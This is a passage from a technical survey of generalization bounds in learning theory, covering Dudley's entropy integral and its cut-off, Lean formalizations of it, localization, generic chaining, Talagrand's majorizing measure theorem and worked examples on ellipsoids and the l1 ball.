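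The estimate diverges, but the true integral is finite. On a fixed sample the functions are points in n-dimensional space, so log N(u) is also at most n log(3/u). However, the √n from this second bound cancels the 1/√n in front of the integral, so using it for all scales below a would add more than 12a, while the cut-off adds only 4a.

The best cut-off is easy to find. The derivative of the bound with respect to a is 4 − 12√(log N(a)/n), which is zero when

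log N(a) = n/9.

For n = 50,000, the chain should therefore stop at the scale where the metric entropy reaches about 5,600. At finer scales, another link adds more to the bound than it removes from the remainder.

With q = 2 the rule gives a = 3C/√n, and the bound becomes

R̂ ≤ (12C/√n) (1 + log(√n/(3C))).

For C = 1 and n = 50,000, the cut-off is 0.013 and the bound is 0.29. The earlier target of R̂ ≤ 0.039, for a test loss of at most 10%, would require C below about 0.095.

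When q is larger than 2, the cut-off controls how fast the bound improves with more data. *Maximum Margin Multiclass Nearest Neighbors* (2014) studies classifiers with k classes whose scores are L-Lipschitz functions of an input in a space of dimension D. Its entropy estimate is (16L/u)^D log(5k/u), which the proof simplifies to (16L)^D log(5k)/u^(D+1), so q = D + 1. The chosen cut-off is

a = (9(16L)^D log(5k)/n)^(1/(D+1)),

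the same value that the n/9 rule gives. Halving it takes 2^(D+1) times as many examples, which is 2,048 times as many for D = 10. With L = 1, ten classes and n = 50,000, a comes out at 6.4, and the whole bound at about 31, which is vacuous.

A cut-off can also loosen the bound when the integral converges without one. *Tight Sample Complexity for Low-Rank Adaptation* (2026) analyses adapting a large model by training only a correction of low rank r. It estimates √log N(u) as √(3rd log(c/u)), where d is a dimension of the model and c is a constant. The proof sets the cut-off to B/√n, where B is the largest root mean square value in the class, and replaces the integrand with its largest value on the range above the cut-off. This puts a factor of log n under the square root in the final bound. Integrating down to zero removes that factor, which would make the bound about 1.8 times smaller at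 rank 8 with B = 1 and n = 50,000.

### Machine-checked proofs

Several groups have checked the entropy integral in Lean. The 2025 version of the paper by Sonoda and colleagues covered the route from the generalization gap to Rademacher complexity. The version in the proceedings of the 2026 conference on Interactive Theorem Proving adds the entropy integral, in the form

R̂ ≤ 4ε + (12/√n) ∫ √log N(u) du, with u running from ε to c/2,

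where c is an upper bound on the root mean square values and ε is any positive number below c/2. The proof follows the halving scales, telescoping sum and finite-class lemma described above, which is why the integral stops at c/2. The main assumption is that the class is totally bounded, meaning that it has a finite net at every scale.

Chaining bounds the Rademacher complexity without the absolute value that appears in the textbook theorem on the generalization gap, a difference textbooks often don't mention. To bound the version with the absolute value, one can apply the entropy integral to the class together with the negatives of its functions, which adds at most log 2 to the metric entropy.

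The more general theorem in *AI4SLT*, presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, has no cut-off:

E sup X_t ≤ 12√2 · s · ∫₀ᴰ √log N(u) du,

where s is the scale of the increments and D bounds the diameter of the index set. The price is an extra assumption that the integral is finite, along with continuity of the process. Someone whose only entropy estimate is (C/u)² cannot evaluate this bound, and needs the version with a cut-off from Sonoda and colleagues.

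Removing the cut-off also makes the proof longer. *AI4SLT* first proves the bound for finite nets and then passes to the limit with Fatou's lemma, a theorem about limits of expected values for nonnegative variables. The supremum over a net can be negative, so the proof subtracts a suitable random variable to make it nonnegative, and this variable cancels in the expectation.

People designed the proofs for *AI4SLT*, and Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, wrote much of the Lean code. The project took about 500 hours of supervised work and produced some 30,000 lines. Lean guarantees that a proof establishes the statement as written, but not that the statement is the intended one. The team found three false statements that the agent had missed in several rounds of reviewing its own work. One bounded the integral of a non-monotone function above by a rectangle, but the step from the sum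 to the integral requires monotonicity. Another required a bound on the ratio N(ε)/N(2ε), which total boundedness does not provide.

Other Lean projects overlap with these two. FormalSLT, a library by Robert Sneiderman, includes Massart's lemma and entropy integrals on totally bounded spaces, and states the continuity and separability assumptions explicitly. *Formalization of Brownian motion in Lean* chains through nets at halving scales to prove the Kolmogorov–Chentsov theorem, which gives conditions for a random process to have continuous paths.

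Sonoda and colleagues continue to extend their work in a public library, auto-res' *Lean Formalization of Generalization Bounds via Rademacher Complexity and Dudley's Entropy Integral*. The library now includes the entropy integral for Rademacher complexity with absolute values and connects it to a bound that holds with probability at least 1 − δ. It also provides covering numbers for finite classes and for families with a single Lipschitz parameter, which makes the final bound explicit in those cases. Covering numbers for neural networks with bounded weights are planned but not yet included.

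## Choosing between one net and the entropy integral

For the class with 100 weights and 50,000 examples, one well-chosen net bounds R̂ by 0.161, while a chain of ten nets gives 0.417. Chaining still wins eventually, because its bound shrinks faster as n grows. How large n must be depends on how quickly the metric entropy grows at fine scales and on the constants in the two bounds,

R̂ ≤ ε + √(2 log N(ε)/n)  and  R̂ ≤ 4a + (12/√n) ∫ₐ¹ √log N(u) du,

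where ε and a are free choices.

### Rates for different kinds of entropy

Suppose first that log N(ε) ≤ p log(3/ε), as for a ball in p-dimensional weight space. A single net with ε = √(p/n) has approximation error √(p/n), but its net term is of order √(p log n/n). The entropy integral converges without a cut-off and gives a constant times √(p/n), so it removes the logarithm. *Uniform convergence at optimal rate and scale* (Alon, Hanneke and colleagues, 2026) describes the same gain for yes-or-no functions. Let d be the VC dimension, the largest number of inputs that the class can label in every possible way. The original bound required about d log(1/t)/t² examples to estimate every function's mean to within t. Chaining and better covering numbers reduced this to order d/t², which is optimal in the worst case.

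Richer classes have entropy that grows like a power, log N(ε) ≤ A/ε^k. The one-scale bound is then ε + √(2A/n)·ε^(−k/2). The two terms are equal at ε = (2A/n)^(1/(k+2)), which gives

R̂ ≤ 2(2A/n)^(1/(k+2)).

The integral's bound depends on whether k is below, at or above 2. When k is below 2, the integral converges at zero and the bound is of order √(A/n). Kakade gives the example of nondecreasing functions, whose entropy is at most (log n)/ε. One net gives a bound of order ((log n)/n)^(1/3), and the integral gives one of order √((log n)/n).

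At k = 2, the exponent in the estimate of Bartlett and colleagues, the integral gives order √(A/n)·log n, against (A/n)^(1/4) for one net. (The *Note on Refined Dudley Integral Covering Number Bound* prints √(log n/n) for this case, but its formula gives log n/√n.)

Above 2, use the rule that the chain should stop where log N(a) = n/9. This gives a = (9A/n)^(1/k), or equivalently √(A/n) = a^(k/2)/3. The integral of u^(−k/2) from a to 1 is at most 2a^(1−k/2)/(k − 2), so the integral term is at most

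12 · (a^(k/2)/3) · 2a^(1−k/2)/(k − 2) = 8a/(k − 2).

Adding the cut-off term 4a gives

R̂ ≤ (4k/(k − 2)) · (9A/n)^(1/k).

With k = 3, halving this bound takes 8 times as many examples, and halving the one-net bound takes 32 times as many.

| Entropy estimate | One net | Entropy integral |
|---|---|---|
| p log(3/ε) | √(p log n/n) | √(p/n) |
| A/ε^k, k < 2 | (A/n)^(1/(k+2)) | √(A/n) |
| A/ε² | (A/n)^(1/4) | √(A/n) · log n |
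| A/ε^k, k > 2 | (A/n)^(1/(k+2)) | (A/n)^(1/k) |

All four cases occur for familiar classes. *Bounding the expectation of the supremum of empirical processes* (Schreuder, 2020) covers functions of d variables with smoothness α (roughly, α bounded derivatives), for which k = d/α. Smooth functions of one variable have small k, whereas functions of ten variables that are only Lipschitz have k = 10. The factor k/(k − 2) grows without limit as k approaches 2, but the bound stays finite because Schreuder's finite-sample version uses the smaller of k/(k − 2) and 1 + ½ log(n/(9A)). For k = 2.1, A = 1 and a million examples, these are 21 and 6.8.

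### The same comparison with constants

For A/ε², the best single net gives 2(2A/n)^(1/4), and the best cut-off in the integral gives 12√(A/n)·(1 + log(√(n/A)/3)). With A = 100:

| n | One net | Entropy integral |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁶ | 0.24 | 0.54 |
| 10⁷ | 0.13 | 0.21 |
| 10⁸ | 0.075 | 0.082 |
| 10⁹ | 0.042 | 0.030 |

The integral gives a smaller bound than the single net only above about 160 million examples, or 1.6 million times A. The generalization bound contains 2R̂, so at n = 10⁶ the integral gives a vacuous 1.08, while the single net gives 0.48 before the confidence term. The pattern is similar for larger k. With k = 4 and A = 1, a million examples give 0.21 for the best net and 0.43 for the integral, and the two are equal at about six billion examples.

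For the p-dimensional class, the entropy integral almost always gives a worse bound than a single net. The integral of √log(3/u) from 0 to 1 is 1.416, so the bound is 12 · 1.416 · √(p/n), or about 17√(p/n). The net term is √(2 log(3/ε))·√(p/n), which exceeds this only when log(3/ε) is above 144. The best ε is that small only with more than 10¹²⁰ examples per weight. At 500 examples per weight, the best single net gives 3.6√(p/n). In practice, chaining removes a logarithmic factor of 3 or 4 and replaces it with a constant of 17.

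The entropy integral has the better rate in every row of the first table but the worse value at most realistic sample sizes. A smaller constant would lower the sample size at which the integral starts to beat one net. For A = 100, the constant 4√2, which holds for nets made of members of the class, lowers it from 160 million examples to about 4 million. If the entropy estimate is for nets from outside the class, the constant becomes 8√2, or 11.3, which is only slightly below 12. Lecture notes from Carnegie Mellon (2016) give the constant 16 for the largest difference between two members of the process and state that it can be improved. With random signs, that difference is on average twice the supremum, so the constant for R̂ is 8. For the p-dimensional class at 500 examples per weight, the constant for R̂ would have to fall from 12 to about 2.5 before the integral matched one net.

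Much of the 12 comes from halving the scale at every step and then replacing the sum by an integral. Neither is necessary. A chain can have just two nets, at scales ε₁ and ε₂, and the argument that proves the integral then gives

R̂ ≤ √(2 log N(ε₁)/n) + (ε₁ + ε₂)·√(2(log N(ε₁) + log N(ε₂))/n) + ε₂.

For A = 100 and n = 10⁶, the scales 0.22 and 0.055 give a bound of 0.064 + 0.073 + 0.055 = 0.19, which is smaller than both 0.24 and 0.54. For the class with 100 weights and 50,000 examples, the scales 0.08 and 0.001 reduce the bound from 0.161 to 0.139. Choosing a few scales numerically is therefore better when the goal is a small bound rather than a formula.

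The 4 in front of the cut-off matters when the only available entropy estimate stops at some scale α. Alon and colleagues show that this coefficient cannot go below 1. Take all functions with values ±α on the sample. The zero function alone is a net at scale α, so the entropy integral above α is zero, but R̂ = α because some function matches any pattern of signs. They also prove a bound with coefficient 1 for functions between −1 and 1,

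R̂ ≤ α + (32/√n) ∫₀¹ √log N(α + t²) dt,

by choosing the nets jointly, so that successive approximations of a function draw closer together. This is the right tool when α is a fixed floor. It is not a general replacement: with entropy A/ε² the second term is about 50√(A/(nα)), and the best α gives order (A/n)^(1/3), a slower rate than the ordinary integral.

### The choice of distance

Both bounds so far use the empirical L2 distance, but the bound from one net also works with the L1 distance, which averages absolute differences. Its approximation error is the largest value of (1/n) Σᵢ σᵢh(zᵢ) over remainders h, and for any signs σᵢ this sum is at most (1/n) Σᵢ |h(zᵢ)|, the L1 size of h. The L1 distance is never larger than the L2 distance. For functions between 0 and 1, MIT OpenCourseWare notes that the L2 distance is at most the square root of the L1 distance. For example, two 0–1 losses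 at L2 distance 0.1 are at L1 distance 0.01. Chaining has to use L2 because the bound from Massart's lemma depends on the L2 size of the links.

Measuring distance in L1 instead of L2 can reverse the comparison above. Suppose all losses are 0 or 1, the nets consist of members of the class, and the entropy in L2 is 100/ε². An L2 net at scale √ε is then an L1 net at scale ε, so the entropy in L1 is only 100/ε. One net now gives a rate of n^(−1/3) instead of n^(−1/4). At a million examples, the one-net bound falls from 0.24 to 0.11, and the entropy integral gives a smaller bound only when n is above five trillion.

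Li and Xu (2026), in *Pointwise Generalization in Deep Neural Networks*, construct two finite classes that show how much the comparison between a one-scale bound and a multiscale bound depends on the distance. Both bounds replace the covering number with one over the prior probability of the functions within ε of a given function. With a uniform prior on a finite class, that probability is the fraction of the class within ε of the function. The multiscale bound uses an L2 distance that combines the sample with the population. The one-scale bound uses the difference between the two functions' generalization gaps, which is at most the corresponding L1 distance. Computing the gap distance requires knowing the distribution, but the L1 distance gives the same order in the second example below.

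In the first class, each example is one of d equally likely values, with d ≤ n, and each subset of the values has a function with loss 1 on the subset and 0 elsewhere. The function with the largest gap has loss 1 on exactly the values that appeared less often than expected. Each count typically misses its expected value n/d by about √(n/d), so adding up the shortfalls and dividing by n gives a gap of order √(d/n). The one-scale and chaining bounds both have this order. For d = 100 and n = 10,000, the expected largest gap is about 0.04, and the complexity terms are at most 0.083 for one scale and 0.118 for the chain, before the constants in front of the bounds.

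The second class has a common value with probability 1 − p, on which every loss is 0, and at least 8n rare values that share the remaining probability p. The functions are again all subsets of the rare values. The sample contains at most n of the rare values, so the function that marks all the unseen ones has training loss 0 and test loss at least 7p/8. The expected largest gap is therefore at least 7p/8, and it is at most 2p. The class has at least 2^(8n) functions, so a net fine enough to separate them would be useless. It is better to treat the whole class as one ball and bound the gap by its diameter, which is of order p in the L1 distance and in the gap distance, but of order √p in L2. Li and Xu prove that the L2 chain cannot improve on order √p, because its complexity term has expected value at least √p/2 for any prior. With n = 10⁶ and p = 0.032, the true gap is at most 0.063 and the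 chaining term is at least 0.089. The ratio of the chaining term to the gap grows without bound as p shrinks.

When both bounds use the L2 distance, chaining is always at least as good as a single net, up to constants. Li and Xu note that neither bound is better in general when the single net may use the L1 distance.

### Localization

Localization restricts the supremum to functions near f*, the function with the smallest test loss, so the bound doesn't have to cover the worst function in the whole class. If f̂ minimizes the training loss, its excess loss L(f̂) − L(f*) is at most the difference between the generalization gaps (test loss minus training loss) of f̂ and f*. If f̂ also lies within L2 distance r of f*, the entropy integral only runs up to about r, and for a p-dimensional class this difference is of order r√(p/n) instead of √(p/n).

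The distance r is unknown, but for some losses r² is at most a constant times the excess loss. Each bound on the excess loss then gives a bound on r, which we can use to tighten the bound on the excess loss. For example, take p = 100 and n = 50,000, and ignore constants. Starting from r = 1, the excess loss is at most 0.045. Then r² is also at most 0.045, which lowers the bound to 0.0095. Repeating this step lowers it to 0.0043, and further repetition converges to p/n = 0.002. The fixed point solves r² = r√(p/n), so the slow rate √(p/n) improves to the fast rate p/n.

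This needs a link between excess loss and distance. The link holds when the loss lies in [0, 1] and the best function has zero test loss, because the square of such a loss is never larger than the loss itself. It also holds for squared loss. In *Fast Statistical Rates for Flow Matching without Curvature Assumptions*, Sahoo, Gaur and Aggarwal (2026) prove for any class that the mean squared distance from f* is at most twice the excess loss plus four times the approximation error, which is the mean squared distance from f* to the true regression function. They apply this to flow matching, a way of training generative models in which a network learns a velocity field that carries random noise to data. For networks with P parameters, the excess loss is of order P/n up to logarithms, plus twice the approximation error. When they trained four-layer networks of width 512 on synthetic data in 2 to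 32 dimensions, the excess error of rectified flow, the simplest variant, fell at close to the rate 1/n, though these networks used an activation function outside the theorem's assumptions.

Localization does little for networks with more weights than examples. With a million weights and 50,000 examples, the unlocalized rate √(p/n) is 4.5 and the localized rate p/n is 20. Li and Xu make the related point that shrinking a radius speeds up the rate but does not explain why overparameterized networks generalize. The faster rate also applies to the excess loss and not to the generalization gap, since even a single function fixed in advance has a gap of order 1/√n.

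The constants are again large. *AI4SLT* formalizes localization for least-squares regression with Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ. Its local complexity G(r) is the analogue of R̂ for functions within distance r of the truth, with Gaussian variables in place of random signs. The critical radius is the smallest r with G(r)/r ≤ r/(2σ). For linear regression on inputs whose matrix has rank s, bounding the covering number of a ball gives G(r) ≤ 77r√(s/n), so the critical radius is at most 155σ√(s/n). The error bound is 16 times its square, or about 380,000·σ²s/n. The expected error of least squares is exactly σ²s/n, so the bound has the right rate but is about 380,000 times too large.

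For entropy ε^(−k) with k < 2, the local integral is of order r^(1−k/2)/√n. Setting this equal to r² gives r² = n^(−2/(k+2)), which for nondecreasing functions is n^(−2/3) up to logarithms, compared with n^(−1/2) without localization. The order r^(1−k/2) omits a factor 1/(1 − k/2), which grows without limit as k approaches 2. Liu (2025), in *Simple and Sharp Generalization Bounds via Lifting*, shows that this growth is partly an artifact of the entropy integral. Liu considers estimating the mean of random vectors when that mean lies in a Sobolev ellipsoid, a set of sequences whose ith coordinate is at most i^(−β) in size. Its entropy exponent is k = 1/β, and the localized rate is n^(−2β/(2β+1)). As β falls towards 1/2, localizing the entropy integral directly gives a coefficient of order 1/(2β − 1), while Liu's method gives 1/√(2β − 1). At β = 0.55 these are 10 and about 3.2. Older localized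 methods that compute the ellipsoid's complexity without covering numbers can also achieve the smaller coefficient.

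## Using generic chaining where the entropy integral is loose

The proof of the entropy integral bound replaces the supremum of a sum of links with the sum of the suprema. It uses the longest link in the class at each scale, even if the function with the longest link at one scale has short links at all the others. Generic chaining instead sums the links of each function first, then takes the supremum over functions.

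### Admissible partitions and γ₂

An admissible sequence is a sequence of partitions of the class F, each of which subdivides the pieces of the one before. The partition at level 0 has one piece, and the partition at level k has at most 2^(2^k) pieces, which allows 4, 16, 256 and 65,536 at the next four levels. Write A_k(f) for the piece at level k that contains f, and diam for the largest distance between two members of a piece. Pathak and Zhivotovskiy (2026), in *A Remark on the Majorizing Measures Theorem for General Processes*, give the standard definition

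γ₂(F) = inf sup_f Σ_{k≥0} 2^(k/2) diam(A_k(f)),

where the infimum runs over all admissible sequences. The factor 2^(k/2) is, up to a constant, the square root of the logarithm of the number of pieces, which is the factor in Massart's lemma. Dudley's chain fixes the scale at each level and counts the functions. Here the count is fixed, and the scale can differ from one function to another.

One can also use nets T_k with at most 2^(2^k) functions (one for T₀) and replace the diameter with the distance from f to T_k. *Chaining, Interpolation, and Convexity II* (van Handel, 2016) shows that the two versions agree up to constants.

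Moving the supremum inside the sum gives Dudley's bound. Let e_k be the smallest scale at which F has a net of the size allowed at level k. Then, as van Handel (2015), in *Chaining, Interpolation, and Convexity*, writes it, γ₂ is at most a constant times Σ 2^(k/2) e_k. Chen, Li and colleagues (2023), in *On Talagrand's Functional and Generic Chaining*, compare this sum with the entropy integral. For u between e_{k+1} and e_k, a net of the size allowed at level k does not exist, so √log N(u) is at least 2^(k/2)√(log 2). Adding up these intervals gives

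∫ √log N(u) du ≥ √(log 2) Σ 2^(k/2)(e_k − e_{k+1}) ≥ √(log 2)(1 − 1/√2) Σ 2^(k/2) e_k,

so the sum is at most 4.1 times the integral.

Koltchinskii and Panchenko's infinite class, in which classifier m outputs a fair random sign times 1/√(2 log(m + 1)), shows how much it matters whether we sum over levels before or after taking the supremum over classifiers. For k ≥ 1, let T_k contain the zero function and the first 2^(2^k) − 1 classifiers, and let T₀ contain only the zero function. Classifier m belongs to T_k once 2^(2^k) exceeds m, and at lower levels its distance to T_k is at most its own size. The factors 2^(k/2) over those lower levels add up to at most 3.4√(log₂ m), so the sum for classifier m is at most 2.9 for every m. If we instead take the supremum at each level, the worst classifier is the first one outside T_k, at a distance of about 0.85·2^(−k/2). Every level then contributes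 about 0.85, so the total is infinite. Stopping the chain where the metric entropy reaches n/9 leaves about 13 levels for n = 50,000, and a total of about 11.

### The upper bound and its tail

Let X_f be a process with sub-Gaussian increments, and choose one function from each piece of each partition. Let π_k(f) be the function chosen from A_k(f), so that π₀(f) is the same function f₀ for every f. For a finite class the chain reaches f after finitely many steps, and

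X_f − X_{f₀} = Σ_{k≥1} [X_{π_k(f)} − X_{π_{k−1}(f)}].

(By convention, the expected supremum over an infinite class is the supremum of the expected suprema over its finite subsets.) The partitions are nested, so both ends of the link at level k lie in A_{k−1}(f), and the link's length is at most diam(A_{k−1}(f)). The piece A_k(f) determines both ends, so level k has at most 2^(2^k) links.

Following the argument that Guédon and Prochno set out for Gaussian processes, require that every link at level k changes the process by at most u·2^(k/2) times the link's own length. One link violates this with probability at most 2 exp(−u²2^(k−1)). By the union bound, the probability that any link at any level does so is at most

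Σ_{k≥1} 2 · 2^(2^k) · exp(−u²2^(k−1)) ≤ 9e^(−u²)  for u ≥ 2.

Outside this event, every f satisfies

X_f − X_{f₀} ≤ u Σ_{k≥1} 2^(k/2) diam(A_{k−1}(f)) ≤ √2·u·γ₂,

if the admissible sequence attains the infimum. (Otherwise, take sequences that come arbitrarily close to it.) The limit on each link is proportional to the length of that link, so the proof never needs a common length for a whole level. Integrating the tail gives

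E sup_f X_f ≤ 2.9γ₂,

and for the signed process R̂ ≤ 2.9γ₂/√n.

This argument multiplies the whole of γ₂ by u, which is wasteful when u is large. A better tail bound starts the chain later. Let D be the diameter of the class, take u ≥ 1, and let m be the smallest level with 2^m ≥ u². Jump directly from f₀ to π_m(f), then follow the links as before. There are at most 2^(2^m) different jumps, each of length at most D. Suppose every jump changes the process by at most 2·2^(m/2) times its length, and every later link by at most 2·2^(k/2) times its length. The probability that this fails is at most 2e^(−u²). Since 2^(m/2) is at most √2·u, the jumps contribute at most 2√2·uD, and the later links at most 2√2·γ₂. With probability at least 1 − 2e^(−u²), therefore,

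sup_f (X_f − X_{f₀}) ≤ 2√2(γ₂ + uD).

Raising u from 3 to 6 lowers the failure probability from 0.00025 to about 5·10⁻¹⁶ and adds only 8.5D to the bound. For random signs, one can avoid the constant in front of the expectation. *Generic chaining and the ℓ1-penalty* (van de Geer, 2012) uses an inequality of Pascal Massart for this. The inequality states that the supremum of the signed average exceeds its expectation by R√(2t/n) with probability at most e^(−t), where R is the largest empirical L2 distance from a reference function. Chaining is then needed only to bound the expectation.

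### Bernstein-type increments

Without symmetrization, the generalization gaps themselves have heavier tails than the condition above allows, if we measure distance in L2. They satisfy a condition of the form

P(|X_f − X_g| ≥ u) ≤ 2 exp(−min{u²/d₂(f, g)², u/d₁(f, g)}),

with two distances. For gaps multiplied by √n, d₂ is of the order of the L2 distance under the true distribution, and d₁ is of the order of the largest difference between the two losses on any example, divided by √n. Chen and colleagues quote Talagrand's bound for this case,

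E sup_f X_f ≤ C₁γ₂(F, d₂) + C₂γ₁(F, d₁),

where γ₁ has the factor 2^k in place of 2^(k/2).

The reason for the second factor is visible in the union bound that Gaïffas and Guilloux (2018), in *Learning and adaptive estimation for marker-dependent counting processes*, derive for learning the rate at which events such as failures occur, given data on each individual. For N functions of L2 size at most s and absolute value at most b, the largest deviation exceeds

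s√(2(log N + x)) + b(log N + x)/√n

with probability at most about e^(−x), up to constants that depend on the event rate. At level k, log N is proportional to 2^k, so the L2 term grows like 2^(k/2) and the other like 2^k. Intersecting a partition that suits d₂ with one that suits d₁ squares the number of pieces, which only shifts the sequence by one level.

In the earlier example, the losses of two networks differ by 1 on 1% of 50,000 examples, so d₂ is about 0.1 and d₁ about 0.0045. The two terms are equal when 2^k is about 500, which corresponds to a level with about e^350 pieces. Network classes often have far larger nets, so the γ₁ term would dominate. Symmetrization removes the γ₁ term.

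### Talagrand's two-sided theorem

For a Gaussian process, let d(s, t) be the standard deviation of X_s − X_t. Talagrand's majorizing measure theorem gives constants c and C, the same for every Gaussian process, such that

c·γ₂ ≤ E sup_t X_t ≤ C·γ₂.

The proof above covers the upper bound. The lower bound is harder to prove and means that no other method can improve on the generic chaining bound for a Gaussian process by more than a constant factor.

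The theorem takes its name from an equivalent form of γ₂. Let μ be a probability distribution on the index set and B(t, r) the ball of radius r around t. The majorizing measure functional is

inf_μ sup_t ∫₀ᴰ √(log(1/μ(B(t, r)))) dr.

An admissible sequence yields a suitable μ if level k gets a total weight of 2^(−k−1), shared equally among the points chosen at that level. The ball of radius diam(A_k(t)) around t contains the point chosen from A_k(t), so the ball has mass at least 2^(−k−1)·2^(−2^k). Substituting this bound into the integral gives at most 1.7γ₂. The covering number is the number of balls needed to cover the whole set, whereas μ can put more mass near points that are hard to approximate.

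This freedom doesn't help if every point of the index set looks like every other. Such a process is stationary, meaning that a group of symmetries preserves distances and can move any point to any other. Fernique's 1974 result shows that the entropy integral is sharp under this symmetry, and Liu cites an estimate of 432 for the constant in Fernique's inequality.

Liu reduces the general case to the stationary one by a construction called lifting. Fix a distribution μ on a finite index set and take M independent copies of the process. Consider all sequences (z₁, …, z_M) in which each index appears with the frequency that μ assigns to it, and add up the M copies at these indices. Permuting the positions turns any such sequence into any other, so the new process is stationary and Fernique's theorem applies. Dividing by M and letting M grow gives, up to constants,

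sup E X_Z ≍ ∫₀^∞ √(R_μ(r)) dr,

where the supremum is over all ways of choosing a random index Z with distribution μ, possibly after seeing the process. R_μ(r) is the smallest mutual information between two variables that both have distribution μ and whose root mean square distance is at most r. Mutual information measures how much one variable reveals about the other. R_μ is a version of the rate-distortion function, which in information theory is the number of bits per symbol needed to store data with a given average error. A net of size N(r) always gives R_μ(2r) ≤ log N(r): find the cell of the net that contains Z, then draw a fresh point from the same cell. The rate-distortion integral is therefore never more than twice the entropy integral, and it can be much smaller because it measures average error under μ instead of the worst case. Maximizing over μ gives back the majorizing measure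 functional, up to constants.

A statistical argument reaches the same integral without Fernique's theorem. Zadik (2026), in *A Bayesian Proof and Interpretation of Talagrand's Majorizing Measure Theorem*, writes the process as X_t = ⟨Z, t⟩, the inner product of t with a standard Gaussian vector Z, and sets up an estimation problem. Draw a hidden point x from μ and observe y = s·x + Z, where s is the strength of the signal. The maximum likelihood estimate is the point t̂ that maximizes

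⟨Z, t − x⟩ − (s/2)|t − x|².

The maximum has expected value W = E sup_t X_t at s = 0, and this value falls to zero as s grows. Its slope in s is −|t̂ − x|²/2, so W is half the integral over s of the estimator's mean squared error. The posterior mean has the smallest possible mean squared error at every s, so half the integral of its error is at most W. Zadik then uses a known identity relating that error to the mutual information between x and y to obtain W ≥ ½ ∫ √(R_μ(r)) dr.

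When the theorem is stated with the majorizing measure functional, Liu's formula with the constant 432 gives a lower constant of about 1/1,730. Zadik's inequality allows 2 in place of 432, which raises the lower constant to about 1/11.

If a sub-Gaussian process has the same distances as a Gaussian process, its expected supremum is at most 2.9γ₂, and hence at most a constant times the Gaussian process's expected supremum. This comparison principle lets one bound the sub-Gaussian expected supremum by calculating the Gaussian one with any convenient method, without constructing a partition.

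### Ellipsoids

Ellipsoids are the simplest sets on which the entropy integral is too large, and they occur in learning. For linear functions w·x with |w| ≤ B on a sample x₁, …, xₙ, the vectors (w·x₁, …, w·xₙ)/√n fill an ellipsoid whose semi-axes are B/√n times the singular values of the data matrix. In suitable coordinates, an ellipsoid with semi-axes a₁ ≥ a₂ ≥ … is the set of points t with Σ tᵢ²/aᵢ² ≤ 1.

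Let the gᵢ be independent standard Gaussians. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the supremum of the Gaussian process Σ gᵢtᵢ over the ellipsoid Σ tᵢ²/aᵢ² ≤ 1 is exactly √(Σ aᵢ²gᵢ²). Its expected value is between about 0.80 and 1 times √(Σ aᵢ²).

The entropy integral, however, is of order Σᵢ 2^(i/2) a_{2^i}. The lower bound follows from comparing volumes. The ellipsoid contains a ball of dimension 2^i and radius a_{2^i}, and 2^(2^i) balls of radius r can cover this ball only if r ≥ a_{2^i}/2. So e_i ≥ a_{2^i}/2.

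Since √(Σ aᵢ²) is of the same order as √(Σᵢ 2^i a_{2^i}²), the two formulas differ only in how they combine the numbers bᵢ = 2^(i/2) a_{2^i}. The entropy integral adds them, and the true supremum is the square root of the sum of their squares. To see why, split the coordinates into blocks, with block i running from 2^i to 2^(i+1) − 1, and let sᵢ be the share of the constraint Σ tⱼ²/aⱼ² ≤ 1 that a point t uses in block i. The part of t in block i has length at most √sᵢ·a_{2^i}, so its contribution to the chain is of order √sᵢ·bᵢ. The shares add up to at most 1, so by Cauchy–Schwarz the total for t is at most √(Σ bᵢ²). Taking the supremum level by level amounts to setting every sᵢ to 1, which no point of the ellipsoid can do. (This outline leaves out the error in approximating the earlier blocks, which by Talagrand's theorem is of the same order.)

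The table compares the two formulas without the constants in front of them.

| Semi-axes | √(Σ aᵢ²) | Σ 2^(i/2) a_{2^i} |
|---|---|---|
| 1/i | 1.3 | 3.4 |
| i^(−0.75) | 1.6 | 6.3 |
| i^(−0.55) | 3.3 | 29 |
| i^(−0.505) | 10 | 289 |
| 1/(√i log i), i ≥ 2 | 1.5 | infinite |

The first four rows are Sobolev ellipsoids, with aᵢ = i^(−β). As β falls to 1/2, the supremum grows like (2β − 1)^(−1/2) and the entropy integral grows like (2β − 1)^(−1). These are the same rates as in the localized problem.

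In the last row, the terms bᵢ are 1/(i log 2), and their sum diverges very slowly. A sample of 50,000 allows at most 50,000 axes, where the sum is only 4.8. Doubling the sum would take about 2^430 axes. An infinite entropy integral can therefore correspond to a modest loss at any real sample size.

Liu recovers the correct order by bounding the rate-distortion integral one coordinate at a time. A coordinate with variance vᵢ contributes an amount proportional to √vᵢ. The coordinate variances of a random point in the ellipsoid satisfy Σ vᵢ/aᵢ² ≤ 1, so Σ √vᵢ is at most √(Σ aᵢ²). Bounding R_μ separately at each scale r would bring back the looseness of the entropy integral, because the worst distribution μ changes with r.

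These results matter because γ₂ is hard to compute directly. Talagrand's theorem guarantees that good partitions exist but doesn't show how to construct them. van Handel describes two bounds for convex sets that use covering at only one scale at a time. The first, due to Talagrand, applies to sets as round as an ellipsoid and bounds γ₂ by a constant times √(Σ (2^(k/2)e_k)²). The second holds for any symmetric compact convex set and replaces the set's entropy number e_k with that of a thin subset that changes with the level k. For an ellipsoid, the thin subset at level k lies inside another ellipsoid with semi-axes c·2^(k/2)·aᵢ², where c is a free parameter. The bound is then of order 1/c + c·Σ 2^k a_{2^k}², and the best c gives √(Σ aᵢ²) again.

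Van Handel proves a contraction principle for general sets. Suppose there are a small number a and numbers s_k(f) such that every subset A of the class satisfies e_k(A) ≤ a·diam(A) + sup_{f in A} s_k(f). Then γ₂ is at most a constant times sup_f Σ 2^(k/2) s_k(f). The proof turns any admissible sequence into a new one whose value is at most a small multiple of the old value plus the desired bound. The principle also gives a short proof of the majorizing measure theorem.

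### The ℓ1 ball

The ℓ1 ball is the set of vectors t in p dimensions with Σ |tᵢ| ≤ 1. A linear function on it is largest at a corner, so the Gaussian supremum is max |gᵢ|, which is at most √(2 log(2p)) on average. As with the matrix nets of Bartlett and colleagues, averages of about 1/u² corners form a net at scale u, so log N(u) is of order log(2p)/u². The entropy integral from 1/√n to 1 is then of order √(log(2p))·log n. At p = n = 50,000, the expected supremum is at most 4.8, while integrating this estimate gives 18.4 before multiplying by the constant 12.

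van de Geer needs this supremum to set the penalty in a common statistical method, which adds λ Σ |θⱼ| to the training loss so that most parameters θⱼ become zero. The penalty must outweigh the random fluctuations of the loss over ℓ1 balls. If the loss is linear in the parameters, the corner argument shows that λ of order √(log p/n) is enough. If it depends on the parameters only through one linear function, the contraction lemma gives the same answer.

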